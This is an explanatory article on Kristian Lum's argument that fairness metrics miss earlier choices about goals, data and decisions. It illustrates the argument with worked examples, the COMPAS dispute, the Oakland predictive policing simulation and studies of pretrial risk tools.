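# Kristian Lum on the limits of fairness metrics

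## What are fairness metrics, and what does Lum think they leave out?

Kristian Lum is a statistician known for her work on bias in machine learning, especially in software used by American police and courts. From 2015 to early 2020, she was the full-time lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco non-profit that uses statistics to document abuses such as unrecorded killings (Amstat News, 2020). She led its project on criminal justice in the United States. While there, she also advised officials in New York City and Philadelphia on building fairer tools for their courts, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Kristian Lum*. She joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2020, then moved to Twitter's machine learning ethics team and later the University of Chicago. She is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she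 leads a team that measures how AI models behave in ways that affect society, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Kristian Lum*. She also co-founded FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms.

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups of people, or how well it works for them. Companies and researchers rely on these metrics when they call a model fair or biased. Lum uses them herself, but she argues, most fully in work with co-authors, that they leave out decisions made before anyone calculates them: what to predict, which records to learn from, whom to score and what to do with people who score high. Any of those decisions can be unjust without affecting the metric.

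### Four metrics in one example

Suppose a court uses a risk assessment tool, which estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again and flags some people as high risk. The tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. Police later re-arrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome, here re-arrest, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

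- The true positive rate is the share the tool flags among people who have the outcome. In group A it flags 300 of the 500, in group B 120 of the 200, so the rate is 60% in both.
- The positive predictive value is the share who turn out to have the outcome among people the tool flags. It flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, and is right about 300 and 120 of them. That is 60% in both groups again.
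- The false positive rate is the share the tool flags among people who do not have the outcome. In group A that is 200 of 500, or 40%. In group B it is 80 of 800, or 10%.
- Demographic parity is the requirement that the tool flag both groups at the same rate, whatever their outcomes. This tool flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.

The arithmetic is correct. A flag gives a judge the same information about a defendant from either group, but among people who would not have been rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

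The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation that produces the gap. With p for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, it reads:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

For group A that is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, and for group B it is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1. Both groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, so the whole difference comes from p / (1 − p), the odds of re-arrest.

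The court could close the gap in false positive rates only by creating another gap. To lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its positive predictive value at 60%, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group, 75 of them correctly. It would then catch 15% of the people in group A who go on to a new arrest, compared with 60% in group B. If the tool instead kept catching 60% in both groups at that lower false positive rate, group A would have 300 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. Its positive predictive value would rise to 86%, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of a new arrest in each group.

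Demographic parity is even harder to combine with equal error rates. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate but different base rates, the tool can flag both groups equally often only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Such a tool flags people who will be re-arrested as often as people who won't, so it is useless for predicting re-arrest.

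### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic was at issue in a 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and followed their records for two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above "low" as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23% of the white ones. It had also rated 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

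Northpointe answered with a different metric, positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants flagged by COMPAS who were later arrested again. The company pointed out that this share was roughly equal across races, and ProPublica's own tables put it at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the tool, showing that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had the same chance of re-arrest whatever their race.

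Part of the argument was about where to draw the line between low and high risk, but the choice turned out not to matter much. The disparity grew when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as high risk. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Black defendants with no new crime were then three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

Both sides had their numbers right. The base rates in the Broward data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, any cut-off that equalises positive predictive values must leave the groups with different false positive or false negative rates. A tool can match the groups on both positive predictive value and false positive rate, as in the 125-person case above, but only if their true positive rates differ. That would not have resolved ProPublica's complaint,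 which covered both kinds of error. Chouldechova also estimated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, with the positive predictive value held at the white level too, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and it is also the same in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction removes the conflict because a tool that never errs has a false positive rate of zero for every group, but no risk assessment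 tool is close to perfect.

Because of this result, somebody must choose which disparity to tolerate, and the mathematics does not determine the choice. Chouldechova tied the choice to the consequences of being flagged. If a court penalizes flagged people more harshly, people who never reoffend in the group with the higher false positive rate receive a larger average penalty than their counterparts in the other group. The extra penalty equals the gap between the harsher and lighter penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. That difference means something else when a flag brings help instead of punishment. Chouldechova still argued against abandoning data-driven tools, citing a large literature showing that they tend to predict more accurately than professionals. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, later proposed moving from a formal to a "substantive"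 idea of algorithmic fairness. By then, Lum and her co-authors had taken a related step by examining the decisions that come before the metric.

### The choices that come first

Shira Mitchell, Eric Potash, Solon Barocas, Alexander D'Amour and Lum posted a catalogue of fairness definitions in 2018, revised it in April 2020 as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and published a journal version, *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the 2021 volume of the *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application*. Much of the catalogue puts dozens of definitions into one notation and sorts them, partly by whose position they reflect. One definition requires equal false positive rates, which are calculated among people whose outcomes were the same, and this suits a defendant's point of view. Another requires equal positive predictive values, which are calculated among people who got the same flag, and the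 flag is all a judge has at the time. The catalogue also covers other kinds of definition, such as causal ones, which depend on whether a decision would have changed if the applicant had been of another race.

Before this, the paper has a long section on choices that the definitions take for granted. The reason, according to the introduction to the 2020 preprint, is that "the formalism itself is not meaningful outside of the particular social context". The journal version keeps the section but omits that sentence from its introduction.

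The goal comes first. A court may want to detain fewer people before trial while protecting the public, and a bank may want profit. Someone who rejects the goal has no reason to accept a model just because it pursues that goal evenly. Turning a goal into a prediction also narrows it. A pretrial tool predicts arrests and missed hearings, but a judge might also consider how detention would affect a defendant's children. Researchers call this narrowing omitted payoff bias, and comparing error rates won't reveal it.

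Fairness metrics also depend on which people are in the population being scored. A pretrial tool scores people whom the police have already arrested. If officers target a racial minority for arrest, the unfairness happens before the tool runs, and a metric calculated only on arrested people can miss it entirely. The same thing happens in lending when discrimination in early screening keeps people from becoming applicants.

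The decision space is the set of actions open to whoever uses the prediction. Technical papers usually reduce a judge's options to release or detention, but judges can also set bail or order supervision, and a court could offer text-message reminders, childcare or transport to hearings. Suppose a defendant is likely to miss court because she cannot pay for the journey. The tool may predict that correctly, and do so at equal rates for every group, but the sensible response is still to give her a bus ticket rather than detain her.

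Developers train pretrial tools on data about people whom judges released, because a person in jail has no opportunity to be re-arrested. No one knows what the detained people would have done if released. A developer can extrapolate from the people who were released, or assume that everyone in a category that judges always detained would have committed a crime. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold. They classify this problem as sampling bias, and distinguish it from measurement bias, where arrests stand in for crimes, and from societal bias, where accurate data reflect an unfair world.

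Their remaining point is about how evaluators add up results. Standard accuracy measures, and the fairness metrics built on the same counts of right and wrong predictions, rest on the assumption that decisions can be judged separately, symmetrically and simultaneously.

- To judge decisions separately is to assume that one person's decision does not alter another person's outcome. A bank that refuses a loan to one member of a family may make it harder for another member to repay.
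- To judge them symmetrically is to count every error of a given type as equally harmful. Refusing a loan for education is likely to change a life more than refusing a loan of similar size for a holiday home, yet each adds one to the same total.
- To judge them simultaneously is to treat all decisions as one batch and ignore what follows over time. A refused applicant, for instance, gets no chance to build the repayment record that the bank's model will look for next year. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument about policing, that prediction can backfire when people change their behaviour in response to it.

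In the two-group example, these assumptions let the 200 wrong flags in group A count equally. One flagged person may spend a night in jail and another may lose a job and a home, but the false positive rate is 40% regardless of how much harm each flag causes.

Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Most technical work considers one attribute at a time, but a tool can appear fair when compared by race or by sex and still perform badly for Black women. Mitchell and colleagues point to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial gender classifiers, which found the most errors for darker-skinned women.

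### What the catalogue recommends

Most of the technical literature treats fairness as a constraint. Researchers pick a metric, then find the most accurate model that satisfies it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest working on the earlier choices directly, though the two versions of the catalogue differ in how they do this. The 2020 preprint is addressed to statisticians, and much of its advice is about method. It recommends using prior data to set realistic costs for different errors, and using causal methods to estimate how a decision affects people instead of assuming the effect.

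The journal version applies the idea to pretrial detention, where its advice becomes political. It starts from a stated goal, quoting civil rights groups who want any such tool to reduce racial disparities across the criminal justice system. Legislators could shrink the population that a tool scores by making fewer things a crime, such as marijuana use. They could widen the decision space by following New Jersey, which all but eliminated money bail. If a court builds a tool, its developers could predict re-arrest for violent crime only, since some researchers think police record it with less error, though the paper notes that this remains in dispute. Laws could require public documentation of the data and the tool's performance. The paper also calls it "crucial" to involve the affected community from the framing of the problem to the final evaluation.

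They present these ideas as a sketch and test none of them. They expect the larger gains to come from decriminalisation and bus fares, which would change outcomes for defendants whichever fairness metric a court preferred.

Lum and her co-authors do not conclude that the metrics are worthless, or that courts should return to unaided judgment. Giving up software would not remove the trade-off between metrics, because a human judge who predicts who will reoffend faces it too. The researchers accept the criticism that quantitative work can draw attention away from the structural causes of inequality, but answer that writing a goal down in mathematical form can also force people to admit what they are assuming.

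### Lum's position in three claims

The catalogue has five authors, so every line may not reflect Lum's own view. In 2018 she discussed the subject in a talk at the first FAccT conference and an interview for Pacific Standard's *Justice by the Numbers*. Her statements there overlap with the catalogue and in one respect go further. Across the two, she makes three claims.

- The claim about data is that a model trained on partial or skewed records will repeat their faults, and a metric calculated from the same records may not reveal it. Lum's short version is "Bias in, bias out", and her best-known case is a simulation of predictive policing in Oakland.
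- The claim about use is that fairness depends on the institution around a model as well as on its outputs. Lum told the conference that researchers should worry about "legitimizing unfair practices" by giving them the approval of science.
- The claim about whether to build is that "sometimes the best solution is to abandon the quantitative or technical approach". The catalogue contains no such statement, and Lum's own version begins with "sometimes".

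## How can a system pass a fairness metric and still be unfair?

Most fairness metrics compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so what they can reveal depends on how people made those records.

### Four kinds of data bias

Lum distinguished four kinds of biased data at the Carnegie Council's panel *Los límites técnicos de la ética de la IA* in December 2020.

- Sampling bias arises when some members of a population are likelier than others to enter the data. If police concentrate on minority neighbourhoods, a crime there is likelier to reach their database than the same crime elsewhere.
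- Measurement bias is a systematic gap between what people record and what they mean to measure. Lum's example was teaching evaluations, where women tend to get worse reviews even when their students learn just as much. She considered such errors especially harmful when they affect one group more than another.
- Societal bias is unfairness in the world that accurate data record faithfully. A payroll file can cover every employee and get every salary right, and still reflect an unfair way of setting pay.
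- Lum had no settled name for the last kind and tried "feature bias". It comes from deciding what to record at all. An organisation that chooses not to collect data on race, for example, will struggle to find out whether its model treats racial groups differently. She thought every data set has this kind of bias.

Lum said that for any of these, one has to ask "bias with respect to what?" A police database is a skewed sample of the crimes committed in a city, but it may be a complete list of the crimes police know about, in which case it has no sampling bias with respect to those. The same question applies to the label. Using arrests to judge whether a particular person broke the law creates a measurement problem, which is how Lum's catalogue with Mitchell and others classified arrests.

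Statisticians can correct some of this bias. If they know who is in the full population, they can give more weight to the groups that the data under-represent. To find measurement bias, they can look for disparities that should not exist, then investigate how people collected the data. Societal bias is harder to correct because people disagree about which disparities are unfair. Lum called the idea of completely unbiased data "a fool's errand", since data will always be biased with respect to something. Rather than give up on data, she wanted people to document whose worldview a data set reflects, why its creators made their choices, and what they checked.

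### A perfect score against the records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders. Police watch group A more closely, so they record 40 of its offenders and only 10 of group B's. A model then predicts the police records perfectly, flagging only those 40 people in group A and those 10 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, judged against police records | 100% | 100% |
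| False positive rate, judged against police records | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, judged against actual offending | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the group flagged | 4% | 1% |

The model has equal error rates and equal positive predictive values for both groups when judged against the records. Its predictions match the records perfectly, so the conflict between metrics does not arise. Yet offenders in group A are four times as likely as offenders in group B to be flagged. The model flags no innocent people in either group, so the unfairness lies entirely in how often offenders go unflagged.

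Demographic parity would expose the gap, because the model flags 4% of group A and 1% of group B. So at least one fairness metric can reveal a disparity caused by biased records. But it can't show the cause, because the figures would be the same if group A really had 40 offenders, group B had 10, and police had caught them all.

Reweighting could fix the example, but it requires knowing what share of offenders police record in each group, which nobody can work out from the police records alone. Police record 40% of offenders in group A, so each record there stands for 2.5 offenders. In group B they record 10%, so each record stands for 10. Weighting the records this way gives the correct total of 100 offenders in each group.

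### The Oakland simulation

In their 2016 paper *To predict and serve?*, Lum and her HRDAG colleague William Isaac looked for this kind of outside information. They chose drug crime because health surveys collect self-reports of drug use from people whether or not police catch them.

They started with 2010 police records from Oakland, California. Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, a simulated set of residents built from census data. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city.

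Next they ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in grid square n at time t:

rate = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

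Here μₙ is the square's long-term background rate, and the sum covers past crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula doesn't include race, but a crime that police never recorded adds nothing to the sum, so two squares with the same amount of drug use can get very different forecasts.

For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately. The paper describes such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime". "The algorithm did exactly what we asked," Lum told Science News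 in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

Lum and Isaac's simulation first assumed that extra patrols would not change how much crime police discovered. They then dropped that assumption, adding 20% each day to the crimes observed in the targeted squares and feeding the enlarged records back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than in the original run, because the extra crimes recorded in targeted squares led the algorithm to send officers back there.

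The 20% was an assumption, not a measurement from Oakland. Since the simulation added crimes only in targeted squares, some drift towards those squares was built in. The exercise does show that the algorithm has no means of correcting for that drift. The simulation also left out deterrence, the possibility that a visible patrol prevents crimes and so leaves fewer to record.

### Objections to the Oakland study

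Some critics pointed out that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents with no arrest, and that the article had simplified the wording for a general audience. She thought the distinction mattered little because reports also depend on how much police and residents document in each neighbourhood.

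Others objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum said the study used drug crime because an independent estimate of it was available, and that the argument applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records. She also noted that the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, was then running a contest that included forecasts of drug crime. This is a fair defence of the study as a demonstration, but it does not show that the twofold disparity would carry over to burglary, which victims often report themselves.

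A more damaging objection is that the baseline survey estimates where drug users live, while police record where drug crimes happen. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum had openly stated the assumption that drug crimes happen near users' homes. In the FAQs she defended it by citing research that most drug use takes place indoors, and by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. The remaining third or so may have involved dealing, which is less likely to happen near home. Some of the 200-fold gap could therefore reflect real drug markets, though only very concentrated markets could explain all of it. The feedback result is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not use the survey.

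### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues reanalyzed field data that PredPol's founders had from an experiment run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from a human crime analyst, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and used reported crimes instead of arrests.

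Officers used the algorithm's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261, counting each division separately. The racial make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly either.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on the analyst's days to 326 on the algorithm's, after an adjustment for the unequal number of days in one division. Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and those of white people from 20 to 32, so the Black share of arrests rose from 49% to 56%. That change in share was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The algorithm's boxes also contained far more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime stayed about level in two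 divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%.

Equal arrest proportions are good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests much worse than a human analyst did, but they can't show that the mix was fair. If an analyst and an algorithm both send patrols to the same over-policed streets, the proportions will match. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis gave no guidance on whether arrests were "themselves systemically biased". They also warned that pessimism might be justified if someone applied the method to arrests or to crimes where police have more discretion. Drug possession, the subject of the Oakland study, is one of those crimes, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

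### What PredPol sent to police

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined the forecasts that PredPol delivered to its customers across the country, which neither study did. The news site Gizmodo had found the company's files unprotected on the web. The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and matched them to census data. Lum and Isaac were among the outside experts who reviewed a draft of the method.

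In 25 of the 38 places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The same was true of Latino residents in 21 places, white residents in 8, and low-income households in 27. The headline figure of 32 places is less striking than it sounds because it counts any place where the proportion of either Black or Latino residents was higher in those neighbourhoods.

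The pattern was also uneven. Across the 38 places, the median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of a neighbourhood's population was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the white share of the population, it was −0.26. Ten places did not follow the trend, in some cases because the software had marked shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas. But the census areas were much larger than PredPol's boxes. When The Markup looked more closely at a small set of areas with stable populations, predictions tended to fall on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

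The analysis is also relevant to one objection to the Oakland study. PredPol told customers not to include drug offences, but its software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey.

The Markup could not establish what officers did with the forecasts because most departments refused to release that data. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of the forecasts there. The Markup also could not check whether the predicted crimes happened. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. That may be true, and it is consistent with the disparity. As in the worked example, someone who can see only the flags cannot tell a real difference in crime from a difference in recording.

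Relying on victims' reports does not fully solve the problem, because people in some areas report crimes less often. Akpinar and colleagues ran a simulation of Bogotá in which software trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting rates, whatever their actual crime rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as evidence that the bias came from the data and not from any one model.

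In a 2018 study, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team adjusted the algorithm towards demographic parity, which narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the change, and MacDonald told The Markup that it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

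The company sees patrols as a service and believes that giving everyone an equal share would underserve the people most at risk. But Lum and Isaac see over-policing as a harm, which they connect with worse health and more chances for police violence. Error rates can't settle questions about how a society distributes the benefits and burdens of policing, or whether people consent to the result. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the focus on racial bias has obscured these questions.

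### Later tests of the feedback loop

Lum and Isaac had to assume what happens when police visit a predicted box. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, estimated this in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the agency changed the list of crimes used for its forecasts. The software kept generating boxes from the old list but stopped showing them to officers, so those boxes served as a comparison group of places with similar risk.

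When officers could see the boxes, serious property and violent crime in them fell by nearly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to nearby streets. But racial disparities in arrests grew. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell around the boxes, with no matching fall for Black people. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the results show the effects of showing police a box, not the effects of a measured amount of patrol.

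The results suggest that the feedback loop can run in either direction. The forecast for a patrolled box should fall if patrols deter burglary, since there are fewer burglaries to record, but rise if officers discover traffic or drug offences that nobody would have reported. Lum and Isaac's assumption of 20% more crime fits the second case much better than the first.

The direction of racial bias can also change. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime data to simulate 300 days of policing there under eight settings. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm was given only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it was given all crimes. The Oakland result may therefore not hold in every city. However, the simulation treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and gave every crime the same 40% chance of being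 reported, wherever it happened, so it left out the uneven recording that Lum and Isaac were studying.

The Baltimore study also compared PredPol with a simpler method, hot spots policing, which maps where recent crimes cluster. Lum had told Science News that she would rather police stick to pins on a map, and hot spots policing is close to a computerised version of that. Like PredPol, it produced feedback loops. PredPol gave Black and white neighbourhoods the most equal shares of police in five of the eight settings, and detected the most crime in seven. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under a hot-spot map based on the past month. Pins on a map would not remove the bias in police records. Lum's argument for them was that everyone can see where the data came from and who made the decision, which the simulation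 did not measure.

### Are police still using these tools?

At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that many of the early predictive policing programmes had ended or changed. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 had already stopped using PredPol. But Ferguson also said that prediction is now commonly part of everyday police systems, and other speakers said that the term "predictive policing" was falling out of use.

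PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, announced in 2023 that it was acquiring Geolitica, and has since integrated the software into its own products, according to Momi in a law journal article. Worcester, Massachusetts, uses one of those products, ResourceRouter, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*. SoundThinking now says that traditional predictive policing can flag minority neighbourhoods because of skewed data, and advertises ResourceRouter as a way to avoid this by analysing non-crime data alongside crime incidents. The non-crime data would not by itself show which crimes police had failed to record.

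The evidence that such tools reduce crime is modest. A review presented at the National Academies workshop screened 161 studies and found only six that used randomisation and real-world testing. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. In one of them, marked police cars in predicted areas of Philadelphia cut property crime by 31%, or three fewer crimes in three months. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, who worked on that experiment, argued that critics should compare algorithms with what police already do, since sergeants have always sent officers to places on a hunch. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, describes these tools as promising if police confirm that they work and add safeguards.

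Police elsewhere are still buying predictive policing tools, including in Argentina and Germany, according to *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026). In the United States, some of the newest uses go well beyond mapping past burglaries. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page covered a 404 Media investigation into secretive Border Patrol units. The units analyse Americans' financial records and other data, then pass tips to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

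## When does Lum say that a system should not be built?

In December 2020, the host of the Carnegie Council panel asked each speaker whether any applications of machine learning should be off limits for now. Lum replied that there are "certain ways that certain technologies shouldn't be used" and that, without controls to prevent those uses, "they shouldn't be built either". She did not name a technology, but the other two panellists were more specific. Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems, called facial recognition unacceptable because of its harm to privacy. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton said that the current generation of tools should not be used for decisions that require procedural justice.

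Lum also hedged in 2018, telling Pacific Standard that abandoning the technical approach is "sometimes" best. That year she asked a conference audience whether researchers who call their models fair are helping reform or "justifying putting a Band-Aid on a broken system". She does not call for a ban on risk assessment or predictive policing in any of these statements.

### The argument and its gaps

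Spelled out, the 2020 answer runs roughly like this:

- Some technologies have uses that are wrong. Lum said this outright.
- If someone builds such a technology, others will use it wrongly unless controls stop them. Lum implied this by making controls the condition.
- The builder shares responsibility for those uses. Lum came close to saying this later in the panel, when she denied that leaving the final decision to a human absolves the maker of a model.
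- So nobody should build the technology until the controls exist.

Lum's rule leaves out the good that a technology might do when used properly. Record linkage, for example, matches entries about the same person across different files. HRDAG uses it to count unrecorded killings, but a security service could use it to track dissidents. Nobody can rule out misuse, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid a method that Lum has relied on for much of her career.

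The rule is more plausible for a product built for one kind of decision and one kind of customer. The maker of a pretrial tool knows that judges will use it to help decide who goes to jail, and can say in advance what misuse would look like. Lum did not draw this distinction on the panel, but her evidence comes almost entirely from such tools.

Lum also did not say who should judge whether the controls are good enough. Raji answered that developers should document their choices so that the public, officials and experts could decide. Lum described watching a group redesign a risk assessment tool in a place she did not name. Many people with different views took part, and she thought the process was "really fantastic", but the judges had the final say. They made clear that they would not use the tool unless it met certain conditions, so it met them. Lum concluded that a diverse group makes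 little difference unless its members have comparable power.

Lum has taken part in such processes herself. She advised officials in New York City and Philadelphia and co-directed the MacArthur Foundation's Pretrial Risk Management Project, which gives practitioners practical guidance, according to Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead*. In New York, she sat on a research council for a tool that estimates whether people will return to court. In 2019, she and Tarak Shah published an evaluation of another New York tool, which recommends defendants for supervised release, according to HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*. The supervised release programme lets defendants stay out of jail if they report regularly to a non-profit.

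Someone who thought all such tools were illegitimate would probably not take this work. It fits the conditional position better, since an adviser can press for controls. But it could also help legitimise unfair practices, a risk Lum herself worries about, because a city can point to its expert advisers even when judges overrule them.

### Bail and guilty pleas

Lum had invited Terrence Wilkerson to speak to the same audience that heard her question about the Band-Aid. New York police had arrested him twice for robberies that he says he did not commit. The first time, when he was 20, he could not pay $35,000 in bail, so he spent 10 months in jail awaiting trial, then pleaded guilty. The second time, his girlfriend raised $2,500 for his bail. He helped his lawyer prepare the case from outside jail, and a jury acquitted him.

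Comparing one man's two cases can't isolate the effect of bail, because the evidence may have differed. In 2017 Lum, Erwin Ma and the Stanford statistician Mike Baiocchi published a study of low-income defendants in New York's criminal courts in 2015. They used near-far matching, which pairs defendants whose recorded circumstances are alike ("near") but whose judges differed greatly in severity ("far"). Chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so a difference in outcomes within these pairs is evidence that bail caused it. Setting bail raised the chance of a guilty finding, usually through a plea bargain, by more than a third. The Legal Aid Society, which collaborated on the study, has used the result to argue for clients' release.

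The study involved no algorithm, but it shows how wrongly flagging someone as high risk can harm them. If a high score leads a judge to set bail that an innocent defendant cannot pay, the defendant may plead guilty to get out of jail. Many risk tools count previous convictions, so the plea would raise the defendant's score if they were arrested again.

### Charges that do not hold up

Lum's most detailed case for controls is a study of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that more than 40 American jurisdictions had adopted by 2020. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) asked what happens when police book people on charges that do not lead to a conviction. Chesa Boudin worked for San Francisco's public defender during the research and had won election as district attorney by the time HRDAG (2020) announced the results.

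The PSA scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It also raises a flag if it predicts an arrest for violence. In San Francisco's version, a grid turned the two scores into one of four recommendations, from release with court reminders up to "release not recommended". The booking charges did not affect the scores, but they could override the grid's recommendation. A robbery charge moved a defendant to the top level, and an arson charge moved the recommendation up one level. Charges could also raise the violence flag, which had similar effects.

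A person with a score of 2 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest would start at the lowest level of supervision. If the officer booked that person for robbery, the recommendation became "release not recommended", even if the prosecutor dropped the robbery charge two days later. Officers have wide discretion over charges, and almost nobody checks them at that stage. The tool is supposed to produce a report within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home quickly, but prosecutors take about 48 hours to review a case.

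The researchers collected the forms from San Francisco's pilot of the tool in 2016 and 2017 and matched them to court records, which left 1,916 usable cases. They wrote code that reproduced the tool's final recommendation 97.4% of the time. They ran it twice on the resolved cases, once using all the booking charges and once using only the charges that ended in conviction. The recommendation was stricter with the booking charges in 27.4% of cases. The code sent 29.4% of defendants straight to the top level when it used booking charges, compared with 8.7% when it used only conviction charges.

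The results by race show how a fairness metric can hide a problem. The table gives the share of defendants affected by charges that did not lead to a conviction.

| Effect of unproven charges | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Sent straight to the top level | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Received a violence flag | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Received a stricter final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

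Black defendants' scores made them more likely to start near the top of the scale, and a recommendation already at the maximum cannot get stricter. Lum and colleagues therefore warned that if a city relaxed its grid to release more people, it could create a racial gap in the effect of overbooking where the final recommendations had shown none.

A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was fair. Some defendants who committed the offence are acquitted, which would make the study overstate overbooking. Others plead guilty to inflated charges because they are in jail or because the first charge sets the starting point for bargaining. That would make the study understate overbooking. The researchers also counted a charge as unproven if the defendant pleaded guilty only to charges from another case. When they removed those cases, the figures fell but the pattern stayed the same.

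Lum and her co-authors suggested two safeguards. A defence advocate could challenge weak charges before the tool runs, although the police report is often not ready by then. The city could also track how often officers choose the heavier of two similar charges, since an officer who wanted someone detained could use the tool to get that result. In January 2020, they questioned "the appropriateness of their use in high stakes settings without adequate controls", referring to models whose inputs depend so heavily on discretion. Lum's answer on the panel eleven months later has the same form.

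### What judges do with the advice

Lum told the panel that a judge using a risk tool can do worse than a judge alone. Risk tools are often defended on the grounds that they only advise and a judge can correct them. She cited the economist Alex Albright's work on bail in Kentucky. As Lum remembered it, judges had treated equally risky defendants similarly across races until a new tool showed them risk scores, after which they gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt more often. She warned that she had not prepared to discuss the study and might be getting it wrong.

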